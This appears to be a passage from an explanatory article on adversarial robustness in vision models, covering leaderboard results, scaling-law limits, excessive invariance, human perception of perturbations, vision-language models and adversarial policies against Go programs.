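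On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the leaderboard's best AutoAttack accuracy is 62.12%, according to *VanillaBench*. The true figure may be a little lower, because that network uses MeanSparse, the same add-on as the CIFAR-10 entry whose accuracy dropped under a stronger attack. The highest published result is 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 percentage points above the previous record. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, after adversarially training a billion-parameter network on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To limit computation, they trained mostly on small images with one-step attacks, and used full-size images and three-step attacks only at the end.

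Robust networks are still generally less accurate than ordinary ones, whether or not Tsipras and colleagues were right that this loss is unavoidable. The 30 robust ImageNet networks in VanillaBench are on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design, and only one is more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.4 points. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss later progress.

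### A fitted limit near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the CIFAR-10 record holder and also estimated how far its method could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula that researchers also use for language models:

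$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ stays constant. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With perfect images, the fitted floor $E$ was 0.48, and the formula predicts a loss close to it, 0.53, at $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The floor corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

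Reaching the human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. The formula was more useful at practical sizes, where it showed that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters then beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one point.

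The 90% figure is a long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could have a different limit. But it is good evidence that scaling up the current method won't solve the problem with any realistic amount of compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the limit came from the test. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The three people then classified the originals, and they were about 25% less accurate on the attacked versions. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

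An adversarial example is supposed to leave a person's judgement unchanged, so these 727 images shouldn't count as failures. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%.

The match between this figure and the fitted limit looks impressive, but it is a poor reason to trust either number.

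The people saw only images that had fooled one particular network, and nobody had designed the images to fool people. Attacks on a less robust network would have looked more like static, and people would have identified more of the images correctly.

Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are much farther apart than the budget. But the invalid images show that changes within the budget can still make people see another class. The measurements don't cover these cases, because an altered picture can look like a deer without being close to any photograph of a deer in the dataset.

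### Networks that ignore changes they should notice

If an attack changes an image of a horse so much that people see a deer, the benchmark still counts the network's label as correct when it is "horse". A network can therefore gain robust accuracy by ignoring changes that alter the true class, a fault called excessive invariance.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated it with an invertible network, which loses no information about its input. Such a network $F$ turns an image $x$ into class scores $z(x)$ and a list $n(x)$ of everything else, and can be run backwards. They combined the scores of one image with the rest of another:

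$$x'=F^{-1}\big(z(x_1),\,n(x_2)\big).$$

The new image $x'$ looked like $x_2$, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as $x_1$. Almost everything people use to recognise the object was in the part that did not affect the classification.

Training for robustness can make this worse. If a change of 0.2 to an image would change a person's answer, a network that keeps its original, correct answer for every change up to 0.3 must be wrong about the changed image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such cases on MNIST. They made small changes that led human labellers to see a different digit, while networks certified as robust to changes of that size kept their old answer. The certificates were correct, but the radius was too large for those digits. A single limit for every image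 is therefore a crude target, since some images need less change than others to become a different class.

A network can be too sensitive to some changes in its input and too invariant to others. If a classifier uses only 100 of 10,000 equally informative inputs, an attacker can easily fool it by changing those 100. But replacing the other 9,900 with inputs from the opposite class doesn't change its answer. We would expect both failures if networks compress their inputs too much, as the University of Iowa researchers argue.

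### Attacks that influence people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built perturbations to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network a first stage that imitates the eye's blurred vision away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel could change by up to 32 grey levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on pictures where the same perturbation had been turned upside down, so the loss of image quality alone doesn't explain the mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues note that attacks built on ordinary networks fool people only when viewing time is short.

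*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time pressure and used a more sensitive question. The researchers showed people two versions of a photograph, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even with changes of only two grey levels. The effect was small, and nobody mistook the photograph for a cat. The researchers attribute the effect to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks respond to, which fits the view that many perturbations contain predictive patterns.

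Perturbations built on robust networks had much larger effects. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations built on ordinary and on adversarially trained networks, with the same limits on their $L_2$ length. Those from ordinary networks hardly affected what people reported seeing, while those from robust networks often changed it and could steer people towards a chosen class. People were nearly as sensitive to these changes as the robust networks were. This shows that an attack on people works better when the network used to build it responds to what people see. It doesn't show that people are as fragile as ordinary networks, because the limits on perturbation length were larger than usual.

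### Whether human vision disproves inevitability

People recognise objects after every change that fools an ordinary network, but this is weak evidence that adversarial examples are avoidable. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so every attack on people so far has been a transfer attack, and many fragile networks also look robust when tested only with transfer attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites a suggestion that individual people may have weaknesses of their own, which go undetected because experimenters can't easily target one observer.

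The theorem that Ford and colleagues used for noisy images shows how demanding complete robustness would be. Suppose someone adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and a person misreads one noisy copy in a million. If the images themselves cause these mistakes, at least half of the noisy copies lie within

$$0.1\times4.75=0.475$$

of one that the person would misread. Spread over the whole picture, that is a third of a grey level per colour value. To withstand every change of length 1.5, or about one grey level per value, on most of the copies, the person would have to misread fewer than one in $10^{50}$.

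No experiment could measure such a low error rate. The theorem also excludes lapses of attention, because it applies only to mistakes that the same image causes every time, and it implies nothing about the clean photograph. So human vision is consistent with the theorems. People might have adversarial examples that nobody can find, or they might make almost no mistakes that depend on the image alone. Either way, human vision is strong evidence that classifiers can resist far more of the known attacks than ordinary networks do.

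### How far robust networks see as people do

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested whether four robust ImageNet networks classify unfamiliar images as people do, as one might expect if robust networks respond to what people see. The researchers searched an image generator's output for pictures that two networks confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures.

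The people mostly agreed with each other. The majority view of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because the two networks compared on each picture always gave different answers, so each human answer matched exactly one of them. One network could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did.

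The better evidence comes from 17 robust networks that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks among the 17 didn't agree with people more often. The pictures were deliberately contentious and lay outside the small neighbourhoods that adversarial training covers, so these figures don't apply to ordinary photographs. Hoak, Li and McDaniel also found only a weak overall link between robustness and similarity to human vision across 144 models and 105 benchmarks.

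Neural networks still have particular difficulty with shape. In September 2026, Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reported on an *iScience* study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University, which compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes. Others kept only a texture, such as fur, or filled the picture with many small copies of the object, which preserves its details but destroys the overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, and the networks did consistently worse than people when they had only the silhouette. The result supports the idea that networks rely on local patterns where people use the whole shape, and such patterns are easier to alter with a small perturbation. Silhouettes themselves aren't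 adversarial examples, because the change is large and obvious.

### Vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, also have adversarial examples. The gradient study by Wang and colleagues tested five of these models, using only questions that all five had answered correctly. After the researchers attacked the pictures with 50 steps of PGD, each model had a different accuracy. At most one model can therefore have stayed at 100%, so the attack fooled at least four of the five on some questions.

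The researchers could compute the gradients of these models. An outsider attacking a closed commercial model can't, and has to rely on attacks transferring from other models. The post about the multi-resolution defence describes attacks that transferred to GPT-4 and Claude 3, but both are now several generations old, so we can't infer from their failures how often the leading models of late 2026 would misread such pictures.

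Newer commercial models still have trouble with shape. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a model can combine local cues into a whole figure. On one set of 60 items, GPT-5.5 scored 18%, and two other recent models scored 28% and 30%, while two people averaged 67%. Two people are too few for a precise comparison. On one type of task, the best model beat the human average. The test involves no attacker, so it measures a difference in perception rather than robustness.

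### Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect in time. Human players learned the trick and won with it too, and it worked against other leading programs.

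The attacker here chooses legal moves instead of altering pixels, so these aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, but attempts to fix the weakness went much as they have with images. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested two kinds of adversarial training and a switch to a vision transformer. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defence.
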